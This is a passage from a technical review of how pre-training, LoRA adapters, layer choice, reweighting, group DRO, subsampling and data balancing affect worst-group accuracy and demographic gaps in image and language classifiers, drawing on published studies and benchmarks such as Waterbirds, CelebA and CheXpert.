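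Models pre-trained on X-rays had higher AUC overall but larger gaps by sex and race than those pre-trained on photographs. CheXpert, one of the X-ray collections used for pre-training, is 78% White, 15% Asian and 7% Black, and the X-ray models did relatively better on White and Asian patients.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the gaps came from fine-tuning by cutting every racial group in the fine-tuning set to the size of the smallest. All the pre-trained models then had smaller racial gaps than a network trained from scratch, which had not been true before. The models pre-trained on photographs still had smaller gaps than those pre-trained on X-rays in most comparisons. Since all the models had the same balanced fine-tuning data, this difference must come from pre-training.

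The benefit of balancing is harder to judge. Given the racial proportions, balancing must have removed roughly four fifths of the images, and Khan and colleagues caution that the figures before and after cannot be compared directly. They also don't report matching disease labels in the balanced set. Several diseases were most common among Black patients, so balancing probably changed label frequencies too. The remaining gaps may also have causes other than pre-training, such as chest drains.

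Changing the pre-training data also helped. When Khan and colleagues added a second X-ray collection to one model's pre-training data, its racial gap fell from 3.09 to 2.82 AUC points and its sex gap from 1.58 to 1.29. However, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet raised accuracy, including for the worst-performing group, but did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups.

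### Low-rank adapters

Developers now often fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes more than the last layer but much less than the whole network. It keeps each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a small correction:

new weights = W + (α/r)·B·A

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, so B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. The factor α sets the size of the correction. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025), the adapters contain 0.24% as many weights as the full model.

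Low-rank fine-tuning could plausibly help or harm subgroup accuracy. The glaucoma paper argues that a low rank favours diagnostic features shared by all patients, since separate features for each group would need a higher rank. But a low-rank update may also be too limited to remove a bias inherited from pre-training. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that language models with low-rank adapters kept more of the original model's toxicity after fine-tuning meant to reduce it. In classification tasks, lower ranks also widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups.

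*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, using two language models with about seven billion weights each and two image models. LoRA made disparities worse in some cases, but in many others it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer.

Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. In *BA-DPO* (2026), a rank-32 adapter on a small language model amplified a gender-coded bias in its training data almost exactly as much as full fine-tuning did. With a correction for the bias, the adapter removed 93% and 84% of it on two measures, while full fine-tuning removed 90% and 79%. But the adapter needed a learning rate ten times as high as full fine-tuning did. Comparing the two methods at the same rate could wrongly suggest that adapters preserve the original model's behaviour.

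Some recent methods add a fairness term to adapter training instead of relying on the data mix. Gao and Doermann (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, penalise demographic information in the model's representations and report smaller gaps in X-ray report generation and in answering questions about skin images. All of these studies compare ranks or training methods, not group shares at fixed label frequencies, so it is still unclear how adapters respond to the group mix.

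### Layers, data and features

Whether rebalancing works depends on which layers the developer trains, how much data there is and whether the network already has the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues varied all three. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on balanced held-out data.

| Starting weights | Ordinary training on the task first? | Layers trained on balanced data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
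|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | Last | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet | No | Last | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | No | All | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Random | Yes | Last | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Random | No | All | 35.6% | 77.8% |

Waterbirds has too few training images for a network to learn good bird features from scratch, so the results depend mainly on pre-training. CelebA has enough images for a network to learn the features it needs, so training on the task matters more. Training all layers on a balanced set was worse than refitting the last layer of a network that had already trained on the larger, imbalanced set, so the imbalanced data were still valuable for learning features.

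Khan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat last-layer training, which seems to contradict this, but the frozen features in their last-layer training had never been adapted to X-rays. For one model pre-trained on photographs, full fine-tuning gave an AUC of 79.3 and a sex gap of 0.92 points, compared with 66.7 and 2.59 points when only the last layer was trained. The equivalent comparison in the table is between the second and third rows, where training all layers also does better, by 11 points on CelebA and by less than one on Waterbirds.

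Better pre-training makes the choice of layers less important. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of ConvNeXt Large, a newer image network pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and got 94.0% on Waterbirds without training its other layers on the task. Training those layers first raised the result only to 94.3%. This is an unusually favourable case because the larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird species as classes. On CelebA, the best results were 88.3% without training the other layers on the task and 92.2% with it. Alloula and colleagues' gains from balancing X-ray views for CheXagent and RAD-DINO likewise relied on features those models already had.

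*SWiFT* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on a small balanced set improved fairness on some datasets but sometimes made the model less fair. Training only the last layer generally gave higher AUC and less bias, except where the network had not captured the relevant features well or had mixed them with biased ones. Freezing the features can also protect against bias in the fine-tuning data. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) pre-trains a network on group-balanced synthetic images, then fits only the last layer to the real, biased images, because full fine-tuning could bring the bias back.

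A frozen layer keeps any bias it already has. Wang and Russakovsky suggest this is why Hadi Salman and colleagues found, in earlier experiments, that pre-trained biases persisted even after fine-tuning on unbiased data. A developer with a small balanced set can start by refitting the last layer, which takes minutes, and compare each group's AUC before and after. If the weaker group's AUC doesn't improve, the features needed to classify that group are probably missing or mixed with others. The next step is to train more of the network, which may take thousands of examples.

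## Is it better to reweight groups, discard data or optimise for the worst group?

Refitting the last layer works best with extra data that represents every class-group cell well. A developer who has only the imbalanced fine-tuning set can instead change how much each cell influences training. Loss weighting, group-balanced sampling and group subsampling all give the cells equal influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives the most influence to the cell with the highest loss.

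The first three methods target the same average loss, but their worst-group accuracy can differ by tens of percentage points, depending on the size of the network and how long it trains.

### How the four methods work

Loss weighting multiplies each example's loss by n / (C · n_c) and minimises the average, where n is the number of training examples, C the number of cells and n_c the number of examples in cell c. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four cells, so the weight is 21.4 for each of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.34 for each of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

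Group-balanced sampling fills each place in a minibatch by choosing a cell uniformly at random, then a random example from that cell. On average, this changes the network in the same way as loss weighting, but the minibatches contain a different mix of groups. With loss weighting, only about three in ten minibatches of 32 images contain any waterbirds on land, each of which counts as much as 21 unweighted images. With balanced sampling, a typical minibatch contains eight waterbirds on land.

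Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. The network then trains on the remaining data (224 images for Waterbirds) without example weights.

Group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested on neural networks in 2019, minimises the highest average loss of any cell by adjusting the cell weights during training:

1. Start with an equal weight for every cell, q_c = 1/C.
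2. Measure the average loss L_c in each cell.
3. Multiply each q_c by exp(L_c / τ), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the sum of q_c · L_c, and return to step 2.

This version of step 3 follows *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the rule in its own method. A smaller temperature τ makes the weights change faster. If three cells have a loss of 0.2, the fourth has a loss of 1 and τ is 2, one update raises the fourth cell's weight from 25% to 33%. Ten updates would raise it to 95% if the losses stayed the same. Normally the extra weight lowers that cell's loss, and its weight stops growing once its loss is no longer above the others.

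The final weights therefore depend on each cell's difficulty rather than its size. Rolf and colleagues note that for convex losses, as in logistic regression, some fixed set of loss weights gives the same solution as group DRO. This is not generally true of neural networks.

None of these methods holds label frequencies fixed. The first three make the cells equal, and therefore the labels too, which raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. Group DRO can move that share to any value. To balance the backgrounds without changing the label frequency, a developer can give each cell a weight equal to half the number of images with its label, divided by n_c. A waterbird on land then counts 19 times as much as a landbird on land, instead of 62 times, and waterbirds keep 23% of the total weight.

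### What heavy weights cost

Group-balanced sampling draws each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. In 4,795 draws, the equivalent of one pass through the data, each of the 56 appears about 21 times, while about 70% of the landbirds on land do not appear at all. The network therefore repeatedly sees any accidental details in those 56 photographs.

Effective sample size is a common measure of how much data weighting wastes. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. When every cell has the same total weight, Waterbirds has an effective sample size of about 650, compared with 4,795 actual images. By this measure, weighting wastes less data than subsampling, which leaves only 224 images.

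Rolf and colleagues analyse the cost by comparing weights with allocations. They consider a fixed classifier and estimate its loss from a sample in which group g has share α_g and weight w_g. The expected value of the estimate depends only on the products α_g · w_g, so a group with half the share and twice the weight contributes the same amount. But the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (1/n) · sum over groups of α_g · w_g² · V_g

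Here V_g is the variance of the loss within the group. The weight is squared, so halving a group's share and doubling its weight doubles the group's contribution to the variance.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the best combination of weights and allocation uses weights proportional to 1/√V_g, which give the lowest variance. For any other weights, switching to these and changing the allocation can give the same expected loss with lower variance. The new allocation gives a larger share of the data to groups that originally had too much weight.

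Suppose group A supplies 10% of a dataset, and the developer wants both groups to count equally. If the groups' losses are equally variable, reweighting gives an estimate of the average loss with 2.8 times the variance of one from an evenly split dataset of the same size. Matching that precision would take 2.8 times as many examples. If the standard deviation of A's loss is twice that of B's, the most precise estimate for a given dataset size comes from making the dataset two thirds A and weighting each A example half as heavily as each B example. Jerzy Neyman derived a similar rule for survey samples in 1934.

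The proposition concerns estimating the loss of a fixed classifier, not the accuracy of one trained on the weighted data. To measure that accuracy, Rolf and colleagues repeated their experiments on different group mixes with importance weighting, and also with group DRO on the two image datasets. CIFAR-4 again best isolates the effect of group weighting, because weighting by group leaves its label frequency unchanged.

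Both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training data. At the best mix, they had little advantage over ordinary training. A well-composed dataset improved accuracy more than either method did, although the comparison somewhat favoured the methods because the researchers let the methods' training settings vary with the mix but used a single setting for ordinary training.

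Group DRO reduced the losses of individual groups more than importance weighting did. One reason is that the importance weights targeted the population mix, which is only 10% animals for CIFAR-4, rather than equal groups. Group DRO also lowered the average loss for the population when animals made up more than 70% of the CIFAR-4 images or older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. In both cases, the group that is scarce in the data makes up a large part of the population. The researchers tested only importance weighting on the three datasets without images. It had little effect on two and raised the loss on the third, Goodreads reviews.

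### Weaker weights are often better

If heavy weights add noise, a compromise between the natural mix and the target mix may be better than either. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) calculate the best compromise for a linear regression in which two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts. The model is not given each example's group, so it has to use a single intercept for both.

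Let s be group A's share of the total weight, α its share of the training data and γ its share of the target population. The error has two parts that depend on s. The first is bias, which arises because the single intercept does not suit the target population, and is lowest when s equals γ. The second is variance, which comes from the limited sample and is lowest when s equals α, where all examples have equal weight. The best value lies in between:

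best s = (γ + η·α) / (1 + η)

η = σ²·(d + 1) / (n · (difference in intercepts)² · α·(1 − α))

In the second formula, σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of features. Standard weights set s to γ, which is right only when n is very large.

Suppose group A supplies 10% of 1,000 examples, the target is an even split, there are 100 features, and the groups' intercepts differ by one standard deviation of the noise. The best total weight for A is 29%, rather than the 50% that would match the target. With 10,000 examples, it is 46%. With 1,000 examples and half the difference in intercepts, it is 17%. When both groups need nearly the same rule, weighting has little bias to remove, so it mostly adds noise.

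No such formula exists for a neural network, so Holstege and colleagues find the group weights by trial. They set aside part of the training data, refit the last layer on the rest with different group weights, and adjust those weights to reduce the loss on the part set aside. They add this procedure to existing methods, including loss weighting, subsampling and group DRO. It generally improved both average and worst-group accuracy, with larger gains when the dataset or its smallest groups were small. However, setting data aside leaves fewer examples for fitting the model.

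### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling beat weighting for networks large enough to fit every training example. Based on effective sample size, we would expect weighting to do better, since it keeps all the data.

When a network classifies every training example correctly and with growing confidence, its loss approaches zero on all of them, and multiplying a near-zero loss by 21 leaves it near zero. In logistic regression, if some boundary separates the labels perfectly and training does not penalise large model weights, training converges to exactly the same boundary however the examples are weighted. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Discarding examples can move it, because different examples may then be the nearest.

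Group DRO has a similar problem. It uses differences in training loss to weight the cells, and these differences become tiny once every cell has almost no loss.

Which boundary a network learns also depends on how many examples it has to memorise. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 birds on an unusual background, 5% of the data. A network that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise, whatever its group. Sagawa and colleagues show in a simplified linear model that training favours the solution with less to memorise. After subsampling, half of the images have an unusual background, so relying on the background no longer reduces the number of images to memorise.

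They also prove that a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst cell if at most about one example in 2,000 goes against the correlation and the attribute is much easier to detect than the label. Under the same conditions, a model that cannot memorise can keep its error on that cell below one quarter.

The experiments used far less extreme data. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of the same design but different widths.

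| Network | Method | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Loss weighting | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, fits all training images | Loss weighting | Lower than the smallest network's | Above 60% |
| Large | Group subsampling | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The large network with subsampling did much better on the worst group than the small network with weights, although it trained on only 3.4% of the images. Label frequencies cannot explain the difference, because both methods give blond and non-blond faces equal influence. Group shares and the correlation are also the same. The methods differ in the number of distinct images and in whether the network can satisfy the objective by memorising the rare ones.

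On Waterbirds, the best small reweighted model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best large model that fitted all the data had 42.4%. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on random combinations of features from a frozen network, and the CelebA network was a small ResNet-10, so neither experiment tests full fine-tuning of a large pre-trained model. When Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned models and searched thoroughly for good settings, reweighting did nearly as well as subsampling.

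Reweighting works better if the network cannot fit every training example. A strong penalty on large parameter values, or stopping training early, can keep the network from doing so. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty improved worst-group error in large reweighted models but raised average error. Choosing the penalty strength or stopping point usually requires group labels on the validation data as well as the training data.

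### What happens in long fine-tuning runs

LaBonte and colleagues tested similar methods on fully fine-tuned models, using the image network ConvNeXt-V2 and the language model BERT. They balanced the labels rather than the groups, in three ways: sampling the rarer label more often, giving it more weight in the loss, and discarding examples of the more common label. They ran each experiment three times and trained until the models fitted the data closely, which for CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual.

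When the rarer label was sampled more often or weighted more heavily in the loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Civil Comments collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing. These datasets have the most uneven labels of the four standard benchmarks, with 5.7 non-blond faces for every blond one and 7.9 non-toxic comments for every toxic one. Over the 20 passes through CelebA, balanced sampling draws each blond face about 67 times and each other face about 12 times. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfit the smallest group within the rarer label, such as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. They did not test this directly, but it fits the account of memorisation in large networks.

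Stopping training early can prevent the collapse. This probably explains why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned their settings using group labels, got good results from the same kind of sampling.

Discarding data avoided the collapse and gave the best result on CelebA, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it removes most of the landbirds on water, already a small group. CelebA's non-blond faces are split almost evenly between women and men, so discarding some of them does not deplete a small group. It keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%.

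To combine the advantages of both approaches, LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture:

1. Discard examples of the commoner label until the labels reach a chosen ratio, such as two to one.
2. Sample from the remaining data so that each minibatch contains equal numbers of both labels on average.

On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until they outnumber waterbirds by two to one keeps about 111 of the 184 landbirds on water, compared with about 56 when the labels are made equal. With the two-to-one ratio, balanced sampling favours waterbirds by two to one instead of 3.3 to one. This mixture of discarding and balanced sampling had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, compared with 79.9% for balanced sampling alone) and on Civil Comments (77.6% with a ratio of three to one). On CelebA it reduced the collapse, but discarding until the labels were equal gave a higher worst-group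 accuracy, 74.1%.

The mixture needs no group labels. Choosing its ratio by worst-label accuracy led to the same ratio as choosing by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. With a suitable balancing method, larger models also did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example. Large networks are therefore not inherently bad for rare groups, but they make the choice of balancing method more important.

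In these experiments, changing the label frequencies also changes the group shares, which is the reverse of the usual confounding problem. Balancing hair colour cuts men's share of CelebA from 42% to 27%, and balancing the species in Waterbirds cuts the share of land backgrounds from 74% to 50%. Researchers who balance only the labels therefore cannot attribute the whole change in accuracy to label frequency.

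Balancing groups as well as classes does not prevent the collapse. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis from the same research group, compares the three approaches with every class-group cell balanced. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and Civil Comments with both balanced sampling and loss weighting. On MultiNLI, it collapsed with loss weighting.

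The MultiNLI result is the most useful for separating the effect of groups from that of labels, because the labels were already balanced. The collapse must therefore come from the way the weights work, not from a change in label frequencies. It is less clear why loss weighting failed when balanced sampling did not. One possible reason is that a sentence pair from the smallest cell has 44 times the weight of one from the largest, so any minibatch containing a pair from the smallest cell can change the network abruptly.

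### Learning a weight for every example

Equal weights for all cells are simple, but there is no reason to think they are the best. Qiao and colleagues learn a separate weight for each example with a method they call Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR):

1. Set aside part of the training data, for example 10%, and train the whole network on the rest by ordinary training.
2. Freeze the network except for the last layer, and fit that layer to the part set aside, starting with equal weights.
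3. Measure each group's loss on a target set, which is half of the validation data and has group labels.
4. Estimate how a little more weight on each example would change those losses, giving more importance to groups with high losses through the update rule of group DRO.
5. Raise the weights of examples that would reduce the losses, lower those of examples that would increase them, and return to step 2.

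The other half of the validation data determines which version to keep. Qiao and colleagues warn against using the same examples for both purposes, because the weights can overfit the target set.

Step 4 uses an influence function, a formula that predicts how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example i = −(gradient of target loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of example i's loss)

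A gradient shows how a loss changes with each parameter in the last layer. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and so how far the fitted layer would move if the example weights changed. A negative influence means that more weight on the example would reduce the target loss. Inverting H for a whole network would take an enormous amount of computation, but it is practical for the last layer because that layer is small.

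The best weights generally raised the total weight of rare cells and lowered that of common ones, but they did not make the groups equal, and examples within the same cell received very different weights. When the researchers mislabelled up to 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds barely fell, because the mislabelled examples from rare cells received weights near zero. Group-balanced weighting lacks this protection because it raises the weight of every example in a rare cell, including the mislabelled ones.

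In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrate instead on the features. They first train a network using only class labels. They then split the training examples into two halves by how clearly each resembles its own class rather than the other, because images that go against a correlation tend to look atypical of their class. They train the network further with a penalty on differences in loss between the halves. They save several versions of the network during training, refit the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

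The table compares worst-group accuracy in percent. MAPLE is an earlier method that learns weights while retraining the whole network. Its estimate of each example's influence is cruder because it leaves out the curvature.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 88.0 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| GSR without the curvature | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
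| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |
| ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | – | 78.7 |

GSR and group DRO are practically level, averaging 82.5% and 82.0% over the four datasets. GSR's main advantage is that it needs far fewer group labels. For Waterbirds, it uses group labels for the 1,199 validation images, while group DRO also needs them for the 4,795 training images. The gain from including the curvature, 3.1 points on average, is more convincing because it comes from a comparison within the same study.

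ProME leads on all three datasets it was tested on, but most of the other figures in the table come from earlier papers with their own training settings. The Civil Comments column is especially hard to interpret because researchers use two versions of the test. One has four cells and the other has separate groups for eight identities, as LaBonte and colleagues explain. Wang and colleagues use the second version, but some of the results they compare ProME with, including the 70.1% for deep feature reweighting, come from the first.

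Their own controlled comparisons suggest that the refit and the choice of network matter more than the new training stage. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies of four variants of that stage differed by up to 12.2 points before the refit but by only up to 1.3 points afterwards. Removing the penalty on differences between the halves did not clearly change the final result (90.7% without it and 90.3% with it). On CelebA, choosing among several refitted networks instead of refitting a single one raised worst-group accuracy from 86.9% to at least 89.3%.

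### Requirements and average accuracy

The methods differ in the group labels they need, in how much tuning they require and in what they do to average accuracy.

| Method | Group labels needed | Main things to tune | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting, balanced sampling | Training and validation sets | Penalty on large weights, stopping point | Falls if a strong penalty is needed |
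| Group subsampling | Training set, and validation set for tuning | Ordinary training settings | 88.9% on CelebA, similar to a small weighted network |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | Penalty, stopping point, τ | Often falls, but can rise if a group is very scarce |
| Label mixture | None | Ratio of the labels | Likely to fall if test labels are uneven |
| Optimised group weights | Training set | Size of the part set aside | Generally higher than with standard weights |
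| GSR | Validation set | Step size, τ, penalty on the last layer | Falls |
| ProME | Validation set | Penalties, versions to save | Main results cover only the worst group |

Qiao and colleagues say that improving worst-group accuracy commonly lowers average accuracy. Part of this loss is unavoidable when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data, because a classifier that ignores the correlation loses useful information. But part may come from the change in label frequencies. A network trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces will label too many people blond in a test set where few are. Weights that balance the groups within each label would avoid this second loss, but the main comparisons of these methods equalise the cells or the labels instead.

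The number of distinct examples in the smallest group may matter more than the choice of method. Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer of the same ProME networks on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, it was 87.6% and 89.4%. The smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, has 56 examples in the training set and 133 in the validation set, while CelebA's smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 in the training set.

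The validation images also have the advantage of being new to the network, so the number of examples may not explain the whole gap. But in six experiments with coloured digits, the gap shrank towards zero as the smallest training cell grew. A developer with only a few dozen examples of a rare cell would probably gain more from labelling another hundred than from weighting the existing ones in a more elaborate way.

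## When does balancing the groups fail?

Balancing does little for a group whose accuracy doesn't depend on its share of the data, and weighting a small group heavily can make a network memorise that group's few examples. Balancing can also fail when data are plentiful and the group mix does matter. The developer may have balanced the wrong groups or lack group labels, or the attribute may affect the input in a way that balancing can't undo. Sometimes the accuracy gap that prompted the balancing arose by chance.

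### Balancing the wrong groups

Balancing the sexes did not close the gap in classifier performance between them for collapsed lungs, and Olesen and colleagues traced much of that gap to chest drains. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a controlled version of this problem to find out which groups a developer should balance.

They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 to detect pleural effusion in 3,225 CheXpert images, with pacemakers as the misleading attribute. In the training data, pacemakers and effusion were either both present or both absent in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the images of the other. For every 4,000 images, the design gives these counts:

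| | Effusion, pacemaker | Effusion, no pacemaker | No effusion, pacemaker | No effusion, no pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sex | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Second sex | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

Each sex supplied half of the images, and half of each sex's images showed effusion. In the test set, all eight combinations of sex, effusion and pacemaker were equally common, so a pacemaker no longer helped predict effusion. Ordinary training reached 89.8% accuracy on validation images with the same correlation as the training data, but only 65.9% on the test set.

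Balancing by sex cannot change this training set, because the sexes are already equal in number and have the same base rate. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and label gives the 500 mismatched images the same total weight as the 3,500 matched ones. This removes the correlation and keeps the label frequency at 50%.

The researchers repeated the design with handwritten digits, CelebA faces and online comments, using other attributes in place of sex and pacemakers. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets and two methods, group-balanced sampling and group DRO. It uses the X-ray attribute names for the equivalent attributes in the other datasets.

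| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, sex and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

The developer had to balance pacemakers within each label to narrow the gap between the sexes. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to how closely the weighted training data can match the test data, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions). The divergence is 0.527 for the original data and does not change after balancing by sex, by pacemaker alone, or by sex and label. It falls to 0.113 after balancing by pacemaker and label, and to zero with all three attributes.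 Groupings with a smaller divergence tended to have a higher test AUC, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

Their further claim, that balancing the wrong groups can be worse than doing nothing, has weaker support for these two methods. Balancing by sex lowered accuracy by about one point, less than the standard deviation of about two. Balanced sampling did not change the data mix here, so the mix cannot explain that method's loss. The researchers also tuned the training settings only for ordinary training. They report harm from sex-based groups in 10 of 16 experiments and no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unexplained.

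The harm is clearer for methods that change the network. CFair, which makes the internal representations of different groups more alike, lost up to 0.14 in AUC on the digits when the groups were based on the attribute standing in for sex.

The researchers advise developers to look for the cause of the errors and define groups by the combination of that cause and the label. Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference, and performance began to drop only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong. If nobody knows which attribute is responsible, the researchers suggest leaving the data unchanged. Finding that attribute is the hard part in practice, and these experiments do not test it because the researchers planted the correlation themselves.

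### When group and label are independent but the model is still biased

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study a form of balancing that makes group and label independent without changing how common either is. Each example gets this weight:

weight = (share of its label) × (share of its group) / (share of its class-group cell)

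In CelebA, 14.9% of the faces are blond and 41.9% are men, so blond men would make up 6.3% of the data if the two were independent. They make up only 0.85%, so each blond man gets a weight of 7.3. This joint balancing removes the correlation between gender and hair colour while keeping blond faces at 14.9% of the data and men at 41.9%. The usual practice of giving all four combinations of gender and hair colour equal shares changes those proportions too.

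Whether joint balancing stops a model from using the attribute depends on what causes what. Schrouff and colleagues represent each task as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In the simplest case, the label affects one part of the input, the attribute affects another, and an outside factor links the label and attribute. In bird photos, for example, the species determines the bird's shape and the location determines the background. Joint balancing breaks the link, so the background no longer carries information about the species.

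It fails when one part of the input depends on both. In one experiment, a network had to distinguish low digits from high ones in images that also contained red or blue noise. The noise was blue if the digit was high, if a second attribute had the value 1, or both. If label and attribute are each split evenly, balancing makes these four combinations equally common:

| Digit | Attribute | Noise | Share of the data |
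|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Red | 25% |
| Low | 1 | Blue | 25% |
| High | 0 | Blue | 25% |
| High | 1 | Blue | 25% |

Digit and attribute are now independent, but every red image shows a low digit and two thirds of the blue images show a high one. The best classifier for this data therefore still uses colour. When the researchers tested the network on images without this link between colour and digit, its accuracy in the worst group was zero. This is expected if the worst group is high digits with red noise, a combination that never occurs in training.

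Balancing can also create a correlation between group and a useful feature of the input. Suppose two groups write product reviews of equal quality, half good and half bad. Readers mark 90% of group A's good reviews and 70% of its bad ones as helpful, but only 30% and 10% of group B's. As a result, 80% of A's reviews and 20% of B's are marked helpful. To bring both figures to 50%, balancing gives more weight to A's unhelpful reviews, which are mostly bad, and to B's helpful ones, which are mostly good. Good reviews then make up 41% of A's weighted data and 59% of B's.

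This problem arises when the input influences the label, as a review's text influences readers' votes, but not in the simple bird example, where the label determines the relevant part of the input. Schrouff and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews in which they had altered common words to mark an artificial group. The table compares accuracy on data like the training set with accuracy on data where group and label are unrelated.

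| Task and training data | Data like the training set | Group and label unrelated | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple case, correlated | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, simple case, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second hidden attribute, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
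| Digits, noise depends on both, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The worst-group accuracies come from the data where group and label are unrelated. Balancing the reviews made the model much less dependent on the group, but its worst-group accuracy was 58.3%, not far above guessing.

The researchers propose a different remedy for each structure. For the reviews, they recommend training on the original data with a penalty on predictions that vary with the group. Balancing the data first would make this penalty counterproductive, because the penalty would then also remove information about quality. When the noise depended on both label and attribute, a similar penalty applied within each label markedly improved accuracy for the worst group. With a second hidden attribute, the penalty did more harm than balancing alone, and the developer has to control for all the attributes involved.

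Few developers know the causal diagram of their task, so Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer what was wrong from the pattern of results. On a subset of CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Pre-training on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy only to 72.6%, and a penalty on the unbalanced data lowered it to 14.6%. They concluded that another attribute probably affects the result. That is plausible, but they could not identify the attribute, and the test set had only 400 images.

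### Balancing images and captions

Hidden attributes are an even greater problem for models trained on web data. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and developers often adapt them to other tasks. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each, some on data balanced by perceived gender and some not.

Representation bias is the model's tendency to favour one gender when an image contains no evidence of either, and corresponds to an uneven group mix in the data. Association bias is a difference in how strongly the model links men and women with occupations, and corresponds to a correlation between gender and occupation in the data. Both measures concern the model's outputs rather than its accuracy for each gender.

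Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data used in training, even if that was only the final 10%. Association bias instead changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of balanced fine-tuning therefore works well against representation bias but poorly against association bias, and the researchers recommend balancing from the start.

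They also tried to remove indirect routes to the same associations. A model may connect pilots with men even if the two are uncorrelated in the data, because cockpits look like machines and the model has learned elsewhere to associate machines with men. Removing the correlation between gender and such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase", further reduced representation bias. But it made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

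Balancing also had a mixed effect on quality, making models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. The balancing algorithm discarded about 10% of the data, including many images of people. Few ImageNet images show people, while more than 40% of COCO images do, so the loss of these images can explain both changes. The algorithm also did not keep occupation frequencies fixed, so the experiment changed more than gender proportions and correlations.

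Balancing no longer reduced quality when combined with a newer training method and a filter for poorly matched captions. The correct caption was among the top five for 87.1% of COCO images with balancing and 86.0% without it. On one set of face photographs, the largest gap between men and women for any occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points, a worthwhile reduction that still left most of the bias.

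### When group labels are missing

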